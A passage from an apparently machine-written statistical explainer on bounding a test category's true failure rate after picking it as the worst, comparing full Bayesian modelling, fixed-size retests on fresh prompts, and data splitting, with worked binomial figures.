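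A full Bayesian model also draws the prior's mean and strength in each repetition. The rates are then no longer independent, because a high prior mean or a low strength makes high rates more likely in all the small categories at once.

#### Retesting on fresh cases

The most direct way to bound J's true rate is to test J again. The tester uses the first results only to choose the category and calculates the exact bound only from new cases. The selection can't bias the new results, so the tester can use any rule to choose the category. The method also doesn't need a prior or a normal approximation.

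If J passes 59 new trials in a row, its upper bound is below 5%. If it fails once, it needs 93 trials for the same bound. These numbers are minimums, because a category whose true rate is below 5% can still fail the retest. If J's true rate is 1%, it has a 55% chance of passing all 59 trials. If its true rate is 3%, the chance is only 17%, so the tester would need a larger retest that allows several failures.

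The tester should fix the number of new trials in advance. Repeating the retest until J has no failures would reintroduce selection bias, this time towards a low rate. The new trials also have to use new prompts drawn the same way as the original five, not rewordings of them.

Splitting the existing data requires no new trials but doesn't work for small categories. If the tester chose the worst category from half of the trials and bounded its failure rate with the other half, J would have only two or three trials for each step. Three passes in three trials give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

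Retesting J also provides no information about the other categories. Even if J passed every new trial, H's exact bound would stay at 28.3% and I's at 25.9%. To lower the bound on the highest true rate, the tester has to add trials to every small category, including those with no failures so far.
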